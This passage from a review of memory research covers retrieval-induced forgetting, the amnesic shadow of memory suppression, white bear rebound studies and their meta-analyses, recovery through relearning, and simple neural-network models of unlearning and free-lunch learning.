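One passage was about the Big Bang, and its questions came in related pairs. In one pair, the first question asked what will happen to the universe in the flat and open models (it expands for ever), and the second asked the same about the oscillating model (it collapses in a big crunch). A reader who has connected the two may think of the big crunch while answering the first question, and so practise both answers.

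Oliva and Storm repeated the favourable conditions with more people. The 64 students tested in the laboratory recalled slightly more neighbours than baseline items for both the object sentences and the passages, but neither difference was significant. The 99 students who took part online recalled clearly more neighbours than baseline items for the object sentences (47% against 39%), but not for the passages. The benefit is probably smaller than Chan found. The protection against forgetting looks more dependable, since retrieval practice did not cause significant forgetting in any of these experiments.

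Integration can also reverse interference between word pairs. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) reviews studies in which people learn *house–rent* and then *house–lease*. Learning the second pair usually makes the first harder to recall. But people who notice the change and remember noticing it may store both answers together with their order, so that each answer helps them recall the other.

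Similarity between words also seems to reduce this forgetting. Anderson, Green and McCulloch (2000), in *Similarity and inhibition in long-term memory*, proposed that a competitor should be forgotten less if it closely resembles the word being retrieved. Hulbert and Anderson report that people who looked for similarities between the words did forget less than people who attended to what made the competitors distinctive.

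Forgetting therefore doesn't always decrease as memories become less related to the practised one. People may still remember a rare member of the category because it hardly competes, or a closely connected fact because retrieving the practised one also brings it to mind. Typical members that they learned separately are most at risk. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found that the forgetting can last a week, but that it disappears if people see the related items again from time to time during practice.

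### Forgetting unrelated events near an act of suppression

Hulbert, Henson and Anderson (2016), in *Inducing amnesia through systemic suppression*, looked for a side effect of deliberately suppressing a memory: forgetting other events that happen around the same time, even if they are unrelated in meaning. Earlier brain scans had shown that suppressing a memory lowers activity in the hippocampus, which also helps to store new events. If suppression reduces activity throughout the hippocampus, people should form poor memories of whatever else happens around that time.

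The team ran seven experiments with 381 people in total. In the basic version, people learned word pairs such as *leap–ballet* and then retrieved or suppressed the second words in the usual way. Between these trials they sometimes saw a "bystander", a photograph of an object in an unlikely place, such as a peacock in a parking lot. They imagined how the peacock had got there and rated how hard it was to explain. To keep the task next to each photograph the same, they judged whether numbers were odd or even just before and after it. Later they saw the parking lot without the peacock and tried to recall what had been there.

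In the first experiment, people recalled 42% fewer objects if the photograph had come between two suppression trials than if it had come between two retrieval trials. This loss is relative, so someone who would otherwise remember half the objects would remember 29% of them. In a second experiment, with the test 24 hours later, the loss was 45%. These losses are the amnesic shadow that Niczyporuk cites as evidence for inhibition.

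The loss grew with the number of suppression trials next to a photograph. In the combined data, people remembered photographs with a suppression trial on only one side significantly worse than those with none and significantly better than those with one on each side. People also forgot photographs they had seen just before a suppression trial, not only just after one. Inattention can't easily explain that, because they had finished with the photograph before the suppression began.

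The shadow also grew with practice at suppressing and was absent in the first half of the session. The figures of 42% and 45% come from the second half alone, so the average loss over a whole session would be smaller. The team focused on the second half because earlier scans had shown hippocampal activity dropping below its starting level only after practice.

Several of the experiments tested other explanations:

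- **Thought substitution.** People who suppressed words directly recalled 25% fewer objects from the surrounded photographs. People who thought of something else instead showed no loss. Both groups were trying to avoid the same kind of memory, so the intention to avoid it isn't enough to cause the shadow. Substitution does not lower hippocampal activity, probably because the person is still retrieving something.
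- **Difficulty.** In place of suppression, people did a hard memory task in which they recalled two words for each cue and compared them with a third. They found it much harder than ordinary retrieval, but forgot no more photographs.
- **A benefit from retrieval.** The comparison photographs came between retrieval trials, which might have improved memory for them. The team therefore added a group who rehearsed nonsense words. Suppression lowered recall below this neutral level (*p* = 0.027). Retrieval raised it somewhat, though not significantly, so part of the gap between the two conditions may be a gain from retrieval.

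A further experiment examined what kind of memory suffers. People saw single words or pictures and judged either whether each thing was alive or whether it was pleasant. Suppressing other memories around the same time did not affect whether they later recognised the item, but it made them worse at remembering which judgement they had made. This fits theories in which the hippocampus stores the circumstances of an event and matters less for a sense of familiarity. The researchers were surprised to find no effect on recognition at all, because damage to the hippocampus usually impairs it a little.

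In the last experiment, 18 people did the task in a brain scanner. Those whose hippocampal activity fell more during suppression forgot more of the context (*r* = 0.55). With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the average fall in activity was not quite significant (*p* = 0.078). The behavioural evidence for the shadow is stronger than the evidence that the hippocampus causes it. Several of the key behavioural results have *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05, but the effect recurred across experiments.

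### Similar losses without suppression

Later work suggests that the shadow is not specific to suppression, although Hulbert and colleagues had taken the result with the hard memory task as a sign that it was. In the "n-back" task, a person watches a series of numbers and compares each one with an earlier one. *Unintended side effects of a spotless mind* (Hulbert, Hirschstein and colleagues) notes that comparing each number with the one two places back lowers activity in the hippocampus, relative to simply responding to the current number. *Amnesia in healthy people via hippocampal inhibition* (Anderson and Subbulakshmi, 2023) reports effects like the amnesic shadow during such tasks.

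Concentrating on a difficult visual task may be enough to make people forget what they learn or are reminded of around the same time. In the conference poster *Inducing Amnesia via Suppressing Default Network Activity through Focused External Perceptual Attention*, Satish, Hulbert and Anderson (2025) had people learn pairs of objects and scenes between visual judgements. People forgot more of the pairs they had learned between difficult judgements than between easy ones. In another experiment, people had already learned the scenes and saw only reminders of them between the judgements. They later forgot more of the unpleasant scenes whose reminders had appeared between difficult judgements than of scenes they had not been reminded of, even when tested with independent probes.

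These results are preliminary but needn't conflict with the earlier one. The hard memory task required people to retrieve words, which engages the hippocampus, whereas a hard visual judgement draws attention outward. If this is right, suppression is one of several activities that disengage people from memory, and disengaging causes the shadow whether or not people want to forget.

### Inhibiting one memory or the whole system

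When people practise *orange*, inhibition is supposed to act on *banana* because *banana* competes for the same cue. The amnesic shadow affects memories based only on their timing, regardless of content. Anderson and Subbulakshmi therefore distinguish between inhibiting individual memories and inhibiting the processes that store, stabilise and retrieve them. Kliegl and Bäuml describe a case of intermediate scope. If an experimenter tells people to forget a list of words they have just studied, they recall that list less well and the next list better. In one account, they lose access to the list as a unit, while the memory of each word stays intact.

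Inhibition of the whole system could also help explain why suppression weakens its target. The word *ordeal* brings *roach* toward mind just as hippocampal activity falls, which leaves *roach* vulnerable. Anderson and Subbulakshmi report that older memories do become harder to recall if they are reactivated during the shadow, even by a cue that people don't consciously notice. So a person could forget *roach* without any mechanism that targets it specifically.

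Broad inhibition could lower recall of baseline items too, which would make forgetting look smaller than it is. Murayama and colleagues found a hint of this in retrieval-practice experiments. The average forgetting effect was 0.51 when the baseline came from separate people who had practised nothing, and 0.34 when it came from the people who did the practice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

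None of these experiments shows whether suppressing *roach* makes *beetle* harder to recall. The retrieval-practice experiments measured neighbours, but people were retrieving words, not suppressing them. Hulbert and colleagues studied suppression, but they chose bystanders unrelated to the suppressed words and took almost all their target words from different categories. This kept similarities in meaning from confounding the measurements, but left no neighbours to test. The evidence that forgetting spreads by meaning after deliberate suppression is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from the small cross-category effects in retrieval practice.

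An experimenter could test this directly by having people learn *beetle* with its own cue, then suppress *roach* without seeing that cue. The experimenter would then compare recall of *beetle* with recall of words unrelated to anything suppressed. If inhibition acts on features that the two insects share, people should recall *beetle* less well than the unrelated words. If it acts on the hippocampus as a whole, recall of *beetle* should be worse only when the reminder for *roach* also brings *beetle* to mind.

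## Experiments on whether suppressed thoughts and memories return

Suppression may also fail to last. A suppressed thought might recover as the effect wears off, or rebound and come to mind more often than if the person had never tried to avoid it. The belief that suppression backfires comes mainly from white bear experiments. Evidence about recovery is more scattered and comes from experiments in which people took a later test or studied part of the forgotten material again.

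### The white bear experiment

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues reported the first of these experiments, which they ran with 34 students. Each student sat alone with a tape recorder and practised saying aloud whatever came to mind. Half then spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, followed by five minutes trying to think of one. The other half, the control group, did the tasks in reverse order. Students rang a bell whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one, and the researchers counted the bell rings and spoken mentions.

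While suppressing, the students still reported the bear more than once a minute, usually after finishing a sentence and falling silent. Students who tried to think of the bear after suppressing it reported it about 22 times in five minutes, compared with about 16 times in the control group, which had not yet suppressed anything. This difference counts as a rebound. The suppressors also rang the bell more often as this period went on, whereas ringing slowed in every other period.

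The groups also differed in timing, since the suppressors were on their second five-minute task and the control group was on its first. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, warn that a difference between groups like these could reflect fatigue. Fatigue would probably have lowered the suppressors' count, but practice at reporting thoughts could have raised it. In many later experiments, the control group concentrated on the thought in both periods. This matches the timing, but people who have already spent five minutes on white bears may have little left to say about them.

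### Explanations of rebound

Wegner and colleagues suggested that distraction turns a person's surroundings into reminders. A student trying not to think about a white bear might focus on the light switch, the experimenter, and other things in the room, thinking of each as something that is not a white bear. When the student no longer has to suppress the thought, those things are still there and bring the bear to mind.

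If this is right, a person who uses only one distracter should have fewer reminders later. In a second experiment, with 49 students, researchers told one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. The table shows the average number of times students in each group reported thinking of the bear.

| Experiment and group | While suppressing | While trying to think of the bear |
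|---|---|---|
| First: control | 7 | 16 |
| First: suppressed first | 6 | 22 |
| Second: control | 4 | 15 |
| Second: suppressed first | 9 | 34 |
| Second: suppressed first, with the Volkswagen | 6 | 21 |

The Volkswagen did not reliably help students keep the bear out of mind, but it removed most of the rebound, as the explanation predicts. Other details fit the explanation less well. Students who mentioned the Volkswagen more often did not rebound less. The group without a distracter also reported the bear more than the control group did during suppression, so these students may simply have been more inclined to report it. It is harder to explain in that way why they spent 116 seconds talking about the bear when they were trying to think of it, compared with 65 seconds in each of the other groups, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

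Wegner's ironic process theory, published in 1994, offers a broader explanation based on two mental processes. One is a deliberate, effortful search for other things to think about. The other is an automatic check for signs of the unwanted thought, which takes very little effort. The check keeps the thought close to awareness, but the search normally keeps attention elsewhere. When the person stops searching, the thought is still easy to bring to mind and returns. The theory also predicts that the thought will become more frequent during suppression if another task uses up the attention that the search needs. Wang and colleagues explain this increase by the automatic check and rebound by the reminders, whereas Niczyporuk describes the check as a possible cause of both.

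Rebound may also occur because forbidding a thought makes it more attractive, a response psychologists call reactance. Wegner and colleagues objected that an order to think about a bear restricts people too. If reactance caused the rebound, students who had first followed that order should have been especially good at avoiding thoughts of the bear afterwards, but they weren't.

Förster and Liberman proposed instead that when the bear keeps coming to mind despite people's efforts, they conclude that they must want to think about it, and do so once they are allowed to. Niczyporuk notes that this model explains some later findings that are hard to reconcile with ironic process theory. But it fits the original experiments poorly, because it predicts that the students who failed most often at suppression would rebound most. The correlation between failures and later thoughts among suppressors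 was −0.10 in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second, and neither was significant. With only 17 students in each of these groups, however, even a moderate correlation might not have reached significance.

### How often rebound occurs

Three meta-analyses have reported a rebound on average. The earliest, by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001), found a small to moderate effect that varied with the thought people suppressed and with how experimenters measured its frequency. The rebound was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, although few studies had included them. *Psychopathology and thought suppression* (Magee, Harden and Teachman, 2012) likewise found that people with and without psychological disorders typically differed little in how often suppressed thoughts recurred.

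Wang and colleagues combined 41 measurements of rebound from 1,636 people. The average effect was small and only just distinguishable from zero (*d* = 0.19, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35). Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

Niczyporuk reports that the rebound effect went in the opposite direction in 18% of the cases that Abramowitz and colleagues analysed and in 46% of Wang's. If the true *d* were 0.19 everywhere, chance would reverse the effect in about a quarter of samples of 40 people, the average size in Wang's data, which is well below 46%. The four largest samples, of 87 to 144 people, all showed slightly fewer target thoughts after suppression. Three of them compared people with their own earlier baseline instead of a control group, so fatigue may have hidden a rebound.

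Unpublished failures could inflate this average too, especially if they come from small studies. One way to correct for that is to draw a line through the results:

$$d_i = b_0 + b_1\,\mathrm{SE}_i^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the effect in study *i* and $\mathrm{SE}_i$ is its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. The intercept, $b_0$, estimates the effect in a study with no sampling error. For rebound it was −0.07, not significantly different from zero. Correcting with the standard error instead of its square gave −0.18, which was significantly below zero and would mean that suppression makes the thought less frequent afterwards.

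Wang and colleagues caution that such corrections can mislead when studies vary as much as these do. A simpler sign of the same bias is that the 33 published measurements in their list of studies average 0.25, while the eight from unpublished theses average −0.09. Eight is few, and some of those theses studied people with disorders, but the gap is what one would expect if experiments that found no rebound were harder to publish.

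Wang and colleagues kept experiments in which the control group concentrated on the target and left out those in which it could think about anything. Even the uncorrected average may therefore partly reflect the effect of concentration on the control group rather than rebound. Most of the experiments tracked the thought for only about five minutes after suppression, so they can't show whether a rebound would last. The evidence that suppressed thoughts rebound is weak, although it doesn't rule out a small or short-lived effect in some conditions.

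### Thoughts that increase during suppression

The evidence better supports the other prediction of ironic process theory, that a demanding task makes suppression backfire at once. In 35 comparisons without such a task, suppressors thought about the target much less than people trying to concentrate on it (*d* = −1.38). In seven more, people suppressed a thought while remembering a string of digits, answering under time pressure or enduring pain, and they showed more signs of the target thought than people concentrating on it (*d* = 0.34, interval 0.07 to 0.61).

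The demanding task may not have caused the reversal. All five positive results came from indirect measures, such as whether people were slower to name the print colour of words related to the target. The two comparisons that used self-reports found fewer target thoughts among suppressors, even with the extra task. The only comparison that used an indirect measure without an extra task also found an increase (*d* = 0.99). Wang and colleagues suspect that the type of measure matters, since people may underreport thoughts they were supposed to avoid.

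A demanding task also makes it harder to concentrate on a thought. Wang and colleagues note that in earlier experiments the task increased target thoughts among suppressors and decreased them among concentrators. The positive average combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much more often suppressors had the thought than people who were neither suppressing it nor concentrating on it.

Trinder and Salkovskis (1994) ran a much longer experiment than the others listed, asking people to suppress their own intrusive thoughts for four days of ordinary life. The suppressors had far more of these thoughts than the comparison group (*d* = 1.67), without any added mental load. Only 32 people took part, but the result suggests that suppressing thoughts of a white bear for five minutes may not predict what happens when someone keeps suppressing a personal worry.

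### Why white bear and think/no-think experiments seem to conflict

Think/no-think experiments usually find slightly poorer recall of suppressed words. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rebound in white bear experiments, because the two procedures measure different things. In a white bear experiment, the bell rings show how often the thought comes up. Participants are unlikely to forget the bear, because the experimenter mentions it in the instructions. A think/no-think test measures whether a person can produce *roach* when asked, but not how often it comes to mind unprompted. In principle, a thought could become harder to recall from a given cue and still occur more often.

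Niczyporuk lists several other differences between the tasks. In the white bear task, people avoid one thought for minutes, while in the think/no-think task they avoid about a dozen words for a few seconds each. Willingness to avoid the thought probably also matters more in the white bear task, since people can think about the bear as often as they like. In think/no-think experiments, forgetting has persisted even when people earned money for each word they recalled, so it isn't just reluctance to answer.

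The wording of the instructions may matter most. Anderson and Huddleston argue that telling people not to think of a white bear is self-defeating, because they have to keep the bear in mind to remember what to avoid. In a think/no-think experiment, the person sees the cue *ordeal*, and the instruction doesn't mention *roach*, the word to be suppressed. Niczyporuk accepts that naming the thought makes suppression harder but doubts that suppression becomes impossible. People in white bear experiments think of the bear less while they are trying not to. In think/no-think experiments, the suppressed word sometimes comes to mind, so people know exactly what they are avoiding, yet these intrusions become rarer with repeated attempts.

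People's reports of white bear thoughts are also hard to interpret, because it isn't obvious whether a thought about the bear's teeth or a passing memory of the instruction counts. Some experimenters have measured reaction times to words instead. These usually show the paradoxical effect, but they don't consistently agree with people's reports.

Niczyporuk concludes that rebound needs firmer evidence before anyone tries to explain why the two procedures give different results. That is reasonable, but she probably overstates the contrast between them when she says that suppression-induced forgetting replicates reliably. Several careful experiments failed to find it, and the average effect is small.

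### How long induced forgetting lasts

*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) provides a stronger test of both rebound and recovery, because it used people's real worries and followed the participants for three months. The 120 participants, from 16 countries, listed events they feared, hoped for or felt neutral about. For each event, they gave a reminder word and one central detail. Over three days of online training, 61 participants suppressed some of their fears and 59 suppressed neutral events. They saw each reminder 36 times in total, for four seconds each time, and stopped themselves from imagining the event.

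Immediately after training, people recalled fewer details of the suppressed events than of baseline events, which they had listed but neither suppressed nor imagined during training. The suppressed events also lost more vividness. Only one person in 120 recalled more details of the suppressed events than before training. Six of the 61 people who had suppressed fears found those fears more vivid than before, but five said the same of their baseline fears. People with higher anxiety or depression scores at the start showed no rebound either, and their suppressed fears lost more vividness than other people's.

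Three months later, recall no longer differed between suppressed and baseline events. The gap probably closed because people had forgotten the baseline details too, rather than because the suppressed details had recovered. People still recalled far fewer suppressed details than before training, and the drop from the starting level was much larger, relative to the variation between people, than it had been straight after training.

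Vividness, by contrast, may have partly recovered after three months. The number of people who rated their suppressed fears as more vivid than before training had risen from six to 14 of the 61. For baseline fears, which people had not suppressed, it had risen from five to 21, so there was no sign of rebound.

The experiment has limits as a test of lasting effects. The same people took both memory tests, and trying to recall all the events on the first could have evened out the events' chances of being recalled on the second. The suppressed and baseline events also came from the same person, so a rebound that affected all of someone's fears equally would not show up. The tests measured whether people could recall a detail when given a reminder, not how often the fear came to mind during the day. Still, if the suppressed fears had been intruding more often, people would probably have felt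 worse. Those who had suppressed fears reported less depression after training, and the benefit remained at three months.

The same problem arises in research on retrieval-induced forgetting when the gap in recall between baseline words and neighbours closes. Suppose people recall 50% of baseline words and 40% of neighbours after 20 minutes, and 30% of each a week later. The forgetting effect has disappeared even though recall of the neighbours fell from 40% to 30%. To establish recovery, an experimenter has to show that recall of the neighbours rose, or that they responded to relearning in a way that lost items would not.

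Oliva and Storm cite several studies in which retrieval-induced forgetting disappeared within 24 hours and several in which it lasted a week. They cite one paper, by Saunders and colleagues, for both findings. Chan's experiments fit the first finding, since the forgetting was clear after 20 minutes but not after a day.

Oliva and Storm also point out that retrieval practice may help and harm a related item at the same time. If *banana* comes to mind while someone practises *orange*, the person may inhibit *banana* but also gets a little practice at retrieving it. Inhibition should fade over a day, while the benefits of practice tend to last or grow. The forgetting could therefore disappear because the benefit grows as well as because the inhibition fades. Oliva and Storm tested half their laboratory participants after one day and half after two weeks, in conditions meant to favour the benefit,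 and found no sign that the size of the benefit depended on the delay.

Hulbert and colleagues found that losses from the amnesic shadow were about as large after 24 hours as in the same session, so they seem to last at least overnight. But that doesn't show that the suppressed words themselves stay hard to recall for a day.

### Relearning and reminders

If a forgotten item is still in memory, a little further study may restore it. In *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2008) had people practise retrieving some words, which made them forget related words. When people studied the related words again, recall of these words improved more than recall of baseline words did, so retrieval practice had evidently not erased them. The larger gain is not by itself a rebound, because the related words started from a lower level and had more to regain.

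In that experiment people relearned the forgotten items themselves. More surprisingly, relearning some items may also bring back others. Stone, Hunkin and Hornby (2001) tested this with a keyboard whose letters they had scrambled. Stone and Jupp (2008) summarise the procedure in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*. People learned where the letters were and then had time to forget. When they relearned the positions of some letters, they also improved on the others. This is called free-lunch learning, and it would be a true recovery, because the score on the untouched letters rises above its earlier level.

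Such an experiment needs controls. People take a test on the untouched letters before and after relearning, and the first test may help them on the second, so a comparison group should take both tests without relearning anything. People can also guess by elimination. Someone who relearns the positions of ten letters on a keyboard knows ten places where the others can't be, and could score higher without remembering anything more.

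Stone and Jupp acknowledge that some studies did not find free-lunch learning. They suggest that differences in materials and procedure may explain this, such as whether people had to recall the items or only recognise them. In their own account, whether free-lunch learning should occur depends on how forgetting changes the connections in a network.

By contrast, people who see some words from a list they have learned usually recall fewer of the remaining words, a well-known effect called part-set cueing inhibition. But the position of the words seems to matter. Stone and Jupp describe an experiment in which people recalled a row of words better when the words shown as cues were in their original places than when they were elsewhere. Position may also have helped recall in the keyboard experiment, since the letters people relearned were in their original places.

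Reminders can also help after people have tried to forget. Goernert and Larson (1994), in *The initiation and release of retrieval inhibition*, told people to forget a list and later showed them some of its words during the test. These people recalled more of the remaining words than people given the same instruction but no reminders. If the instruction had blocked access to the list as a whole, seeing a few of its words may have restored that access. When people already have access to the list, reminders don't improve recall in this way and may impair it.

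The keyboard learners had forgotten because time had passed, Storm's participants because they had practised related words, and Goernert and Larson's because they had been told to forget a whole list. None of them had suppressed individual memories in response to reminders, as people do in think/no-think experiments. A person who has lost access to a list may regain many of its words from a few reminders, but the same need not happen when someone has suppressed *roach* sixteen times and then restudies *ordeal–roach* or another pair from the list. Evidence of recovery in each study therefore has to be judged by how the forgetting arose, whether recall itself rose, and what people saw or studied between the forgetting and the test.

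## Mathematical models of spillover and recovery in shared storage

People who relearned part of a scrambled keyboard seemed to recover other letters too, and simple models of neural networks may explain why. A network stores many items in the same weights, so weakening one item may damage others, and repairing those others may bring the weakened item back.

### How changing one item changes another

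The simplest such network is a linear unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results to give one output, $y = w\cdot x$. An item is a list of inputs $x$ paired with its correct output. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that every input list has length 1, meaning that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. The overlap between two items is $\rho = x_a\cdot x_b$, which is 1 if their inputs are identical and 0 if their inputs are orthogonal.

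A gradient step on the target moves the weights along the target's inputs, so it shifts the output of every other item in proportion to that item's overlap with the target, as in Palit and colleagues' model of factual recall. If the target's output falls by 1, the output of an item falls by 0.9 if its overlap is 0.9 and by 0.3 if its overlap is 0.3.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out what gradient ascent then does to the loss. Their linear unit has learned from more examples than it has weights, and the correct outputs contain random noise, so it can't fit every example exactly. It starts with some error $e_f$ on the item it should forget. Each step of ascent multiplies that error by 1 + 2η, where η is the step size, and shifts the error on a kept item by ρ times as much. After *T* steps, the error on the kept item has gone from $e_q$ to

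$$e_q + \rho\,[(1+2\eta)^T-1]\,e_f$$

The loss is the square of this error. In a large training set the errors on two different examples are almost unrelated, so the term that multiplies $e_q$ by $e_f$ averages out to nearly zero. The expected increase in loss is then about

$$\rho^2\,[(1+2\eta)^T-1]^2\,\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Dolgova and Stich measure this increase against the retrained reference. Removing one example from a large training set hardly changes the retrained model, so a comparison with the original model would give almost the same answer.

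The factor ρ² is 0.81, 0.09 and 0 for overlaps of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, so a neighbour with three times the overlap has nine times the excess loss. The excess loss also depends on how long the ascent continues. With a step size of 0.05, the factor in square brackets, once squared, is about 2.5 after 10 steps and 33 after 20. An item with an overlap of 0.3 therefore has more excess loss after 20 steps than an item with an overlap of 0.9 has after 10.

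The formula describes an average. If a kept item's error has the opposite sign to the push it receives, its loss falls at first, so a few neighbours may improve for a while as the rest get worse.

### Random labels and repair with retained data

Dolgova and Stich found a similar dependence on overlap when they analysed the random labels method. Here the unit outputs a score that is then converted into a probability, with a score of 0 meaning 50%. They assume at least as many weights as examples. If there is one example to forget and no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training), the score on a kept example shifts by ρ times the shift on the forgotten one. With several examples to forget, the shift depends on how much of the kept example's input a combination of the forgotten inputs could reproduce. If training on random labels continues long enough with weight decay,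 every score drifts to 0, even for examples unrelated to the forget set.

Dolgova and Stich prove that fine-tuning on the retain set, in the limit of long training and very weak weight decay, restores agreement with the retrained reference on every retained example. But it doesn't guarantee agreement on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones.

A small case with invented numbers shows why. A retained example has inputs (1, 0) and a score of 2, or a probability of 88%. The example to forget has inputs (0.6, 0.8). A model retrained without it has weights (2, 0) and gives it a score of 1.2, or 77%, only because it resembles the retained example. Unlearning with random labels pushes that score to 0, or 50%. The only weights that produce this score and keep the retained example's score at 2 are (2, −1.5). A new example with inputs (0.8, 0.6) lies between the other two. The retrained model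 gives it 83% and the unlearned model gives it 67%, even though both models give the retained example the same score.

The damage in this case comes from choosing 50% as the target answer. Dolgova and Stich conclude that an unlearning method should train the model toward the answers a retrained model would give on the forget set, and they tried to approximate those answers in image experiments.

### Hinton and Plaut's blurred memories

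Researchers began studying the reverse effect, in which repairing some items helps others, twenty years before the theorems about it. Hinton and Sejnowski described it in 1986, in a chapter on networks called Boltzmann machines. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, then demonstrated and analysed it in a more ordinary network.

Hinton and Plaut trained a network with 10 input units, 100 units in a middle layer and 10 output units on 100 random pairings of one string of ten binary digits with another. They then "blurred" these memories by training the network on five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as fast. The result was similar when they retrained it on only 10. Because the pairs were random, the network could not have inferred the other 90 from those 10.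 They improved because retraining pushed the weights back toward their old values, which worked for all 100 pairs.

In a linear unit, this benefit depends on the same ρ² as the damage from gradient ascent. Suppose forgetting adds a small random change to every weight. If items *a* and *b* have a positive overlap, the change tends to shift their outputs in the same direction, so correcting *a* usually helps *b*. If the overlap is negative, their errors tend to have opposite signs, but correcting *a* also moves the two outputs in opposite directions, so it again tends to help *b*. On average, completely relearning *a* removes a share ρ² of the squared error on *b*, which is 81% for an overlap of 0.9, 9% for 0.3, and nothing for 0. Relearning the neighbours that gradient ascent on the target would damage most would therefore also do the most to restore the target.

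Hinton and Plaut noticed that retraining on *a* helps *b* less and less as it goes on. In the linear unit, three-quarters of the average benefit to *b* comes by the time the error on *a* has halved. The last bit of retraining adds almost nothing to that benefit but does not reverse it.

The analysis also covers retraining on many items at once. For random inputs of zeros and ones, retraining on one item initially improves another by about a quarter as much as retraining on that other item directly. With 50 items in retraining, an item outside the group gets 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units of help. An item inside it gets 1 unit from itself and 49 × 0.25 from the others, or 13.25. The outside item therefore gets 94% as much help as the inside item, which is consistent with the nearly equal improvement in the simulation. With 10 items, it gets 77% as much.

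To use this effect, Hinton and Plaut gave every connection a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that soon decays to zero. Rehearsing a few old items sets the fast weights so that they cancel the recent changes, and most of the old knowledge becomes available again. This recovery is temporary, because the newer knowledge returns once the fast weights decay.

### Recovery after learning something unrelated

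Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, asked whether a network could recover old items without relearning any of them. They trained a network of the same size on 100 pairs, degraded its performance by teaching it five new ones, and then taught it another five. After one pass through the last five, performance on the original 100 had improved in 241 of 380 runs (63%), but after the fifth pass fewer than half the runs still showed an improvement. When they degraded the network with random changes to its weights instead, 65% of runs improved after one pass, and more than half stayed improved for all 50 passes.

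The explanation treats the original weights as the centre of a sphere and forgetting as a move to its surface. With only two weights, the sphere is a circle. A straight path from a point on the circle to an unrelated point outside it often passes through the inside of the circle first, which brings the weights closer to their original values. With thousands of weights, almost every such path passes through the inside of the sphere.

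The geometry therefore suggests that early improvement should be nearly certain, well above 63%. Harvey and Stone attribute the difference to their simplifying assumptions, since real training doesn't follow straight lines and a task usually has many solutions. They also report Hinton's suggestion that training on something new may make the network's outputs less extreme, which can reduce error without restoring any memory. In either case, a brief improvement after training on new material doesn't show that the material contained anything about the lost items.

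### The free-lunch theorems

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved under what conditions relearning some items should help the rest. They explain the idea with a unit that has two weights, so each setting of the weights is a point on a plane. The settings that give the right output for item *A* form a line, and those for item *B* form another. Once the unit has learned both, its weights are at the point where the lines cross. Forgetting moves them to a random point on a circle around the crossing. Relearning *B* then moves them to the nearest point on *B*'s line.

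The error on *A* is the squared distance from the weights to *A*'s line. Moving the weights to *B*'s line usually shortens that distance, but it can lengthen it, for example if the weights had drifted along *A*'s line, so that *A* was still correct. Across random pairs of items, relearning one helps the other 68% of the time.

For a unit with *n* weights, Stone and Jupp suppose that it learns $n_1 + n_2$ items, forgets them partially through a random change *v* to its weights, and relearns $n_2$ of them. The total number of items can't exceed *n*. If δ is the fall in squared error on the $n_1$ items that it didn't relearn, the expected fall per item is

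$$E[\delta/n_1] = \frac{n_2}{n^2}\,E\lVert x\rVert^2\,E\lVert v\rVert^2$$

They then choose a scale on which each input has a variance of 1, so $E\lVert x\rVert^2$ equals $n$, and the random change has length 1 however many weights there are. The expected fall becomes $n_2/n$. On this scale each item's squared error averages 1 before relearning, so $n_2/n$ is also the proportion of the error that relearning removes.

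This happens because relearning $n_2$ items undoes the random change along $n_2$ of the $n$ independent directions in which the weights can move, and a random item depends on all the directions about equally. If a unit with 100 weights relearns 90 of its 100 items, its error on the other ten falls by 90%. With 1,000 weights, relearning the same 90 items reduces that error by only 9%, because the change along the other 910 directions remains. Stone and Jupp infer that removing unused connections would strengthen the effect, and suggest this as one possible benefit of synaptic pruning in the brain.

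They also prove that relearning some items is always more likely than not to help the remaining ones. If the numbers of relearned and remaining items grow in proportion to the number of weights, the probability of this approaches 1. For 100 weights, 50 relearned items and 50 remaining items, their formula gives a probability above 90%. A large network may therefore benefit almost every time, even if the benefit is small.

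Another of their theorems concerns the control condition in the keyboard research. If the unit learns new items instead of relearning old ones, the expected benefit to the remaining items is smaller. The difference matters because free-lunch learning is easy to confuse with ordinary generalization. Someone who relearns that most English plurals end in *s* can work out plurals they never relearned. In the theorems, the items are random, so no rule connects them, and the benefit exists only because the unit once learned them all together.

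### When relearning makes the rest worse

Whether relearning some items improves memory for the others depends on how the forgetting happened. In 2008, Stone and Jupp replaced random changes to the weights with decay, in which all the weights shrink toward zero by the same proportion. Relearning some items then makes memory for the others worse on average.

Suppose that decay halves every weight, so an item with a correct output of 1 now gives 0.5. Relearning it raises its output by 0.5, and if its overlap with a second item is 0.6, the second item's output rises by 0.3. If the second item's correct output is also 1, its output improves from 0.5 to 0.8, but if the correct output is −1, its output moves further from it, from −0.5 to −0.2. When both cases are equally likely, the second item's average squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

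Under random drift, an item's inputs determine the direction of its output error, so items with similar inputs tend to err in the same direction, and correcting one helps the other. Under decay, the error depends on the correct output. Stone and Jupp assume that correct outputs are random and unrelated to the inputs, so correcting one item is as likely to push another item's output the wrong way as the right way, and this extra movement adds error.

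In simulations, a unit with 100 weights learned 100 items. After its weights shrank to a fraction *r* of their original size, it relearned 50 of the items. This relearning raised the squared error on each of the other 50 by about $(1-r)^2$. The shrinking had already caused an average squared error of that size, so relearning half the items roughly doubled the error on the rest.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that outputs are random. If similar items tend to have similar answers, as many related facts do, decay will also push their outputs off in the same direction, and relearning one may help the other. No one knows whether drift or decay is closer to how the brain forgets. Stone and Jupp point out that drift would preserve the benefits of relearning, while decay would save energy by making neurons less active.

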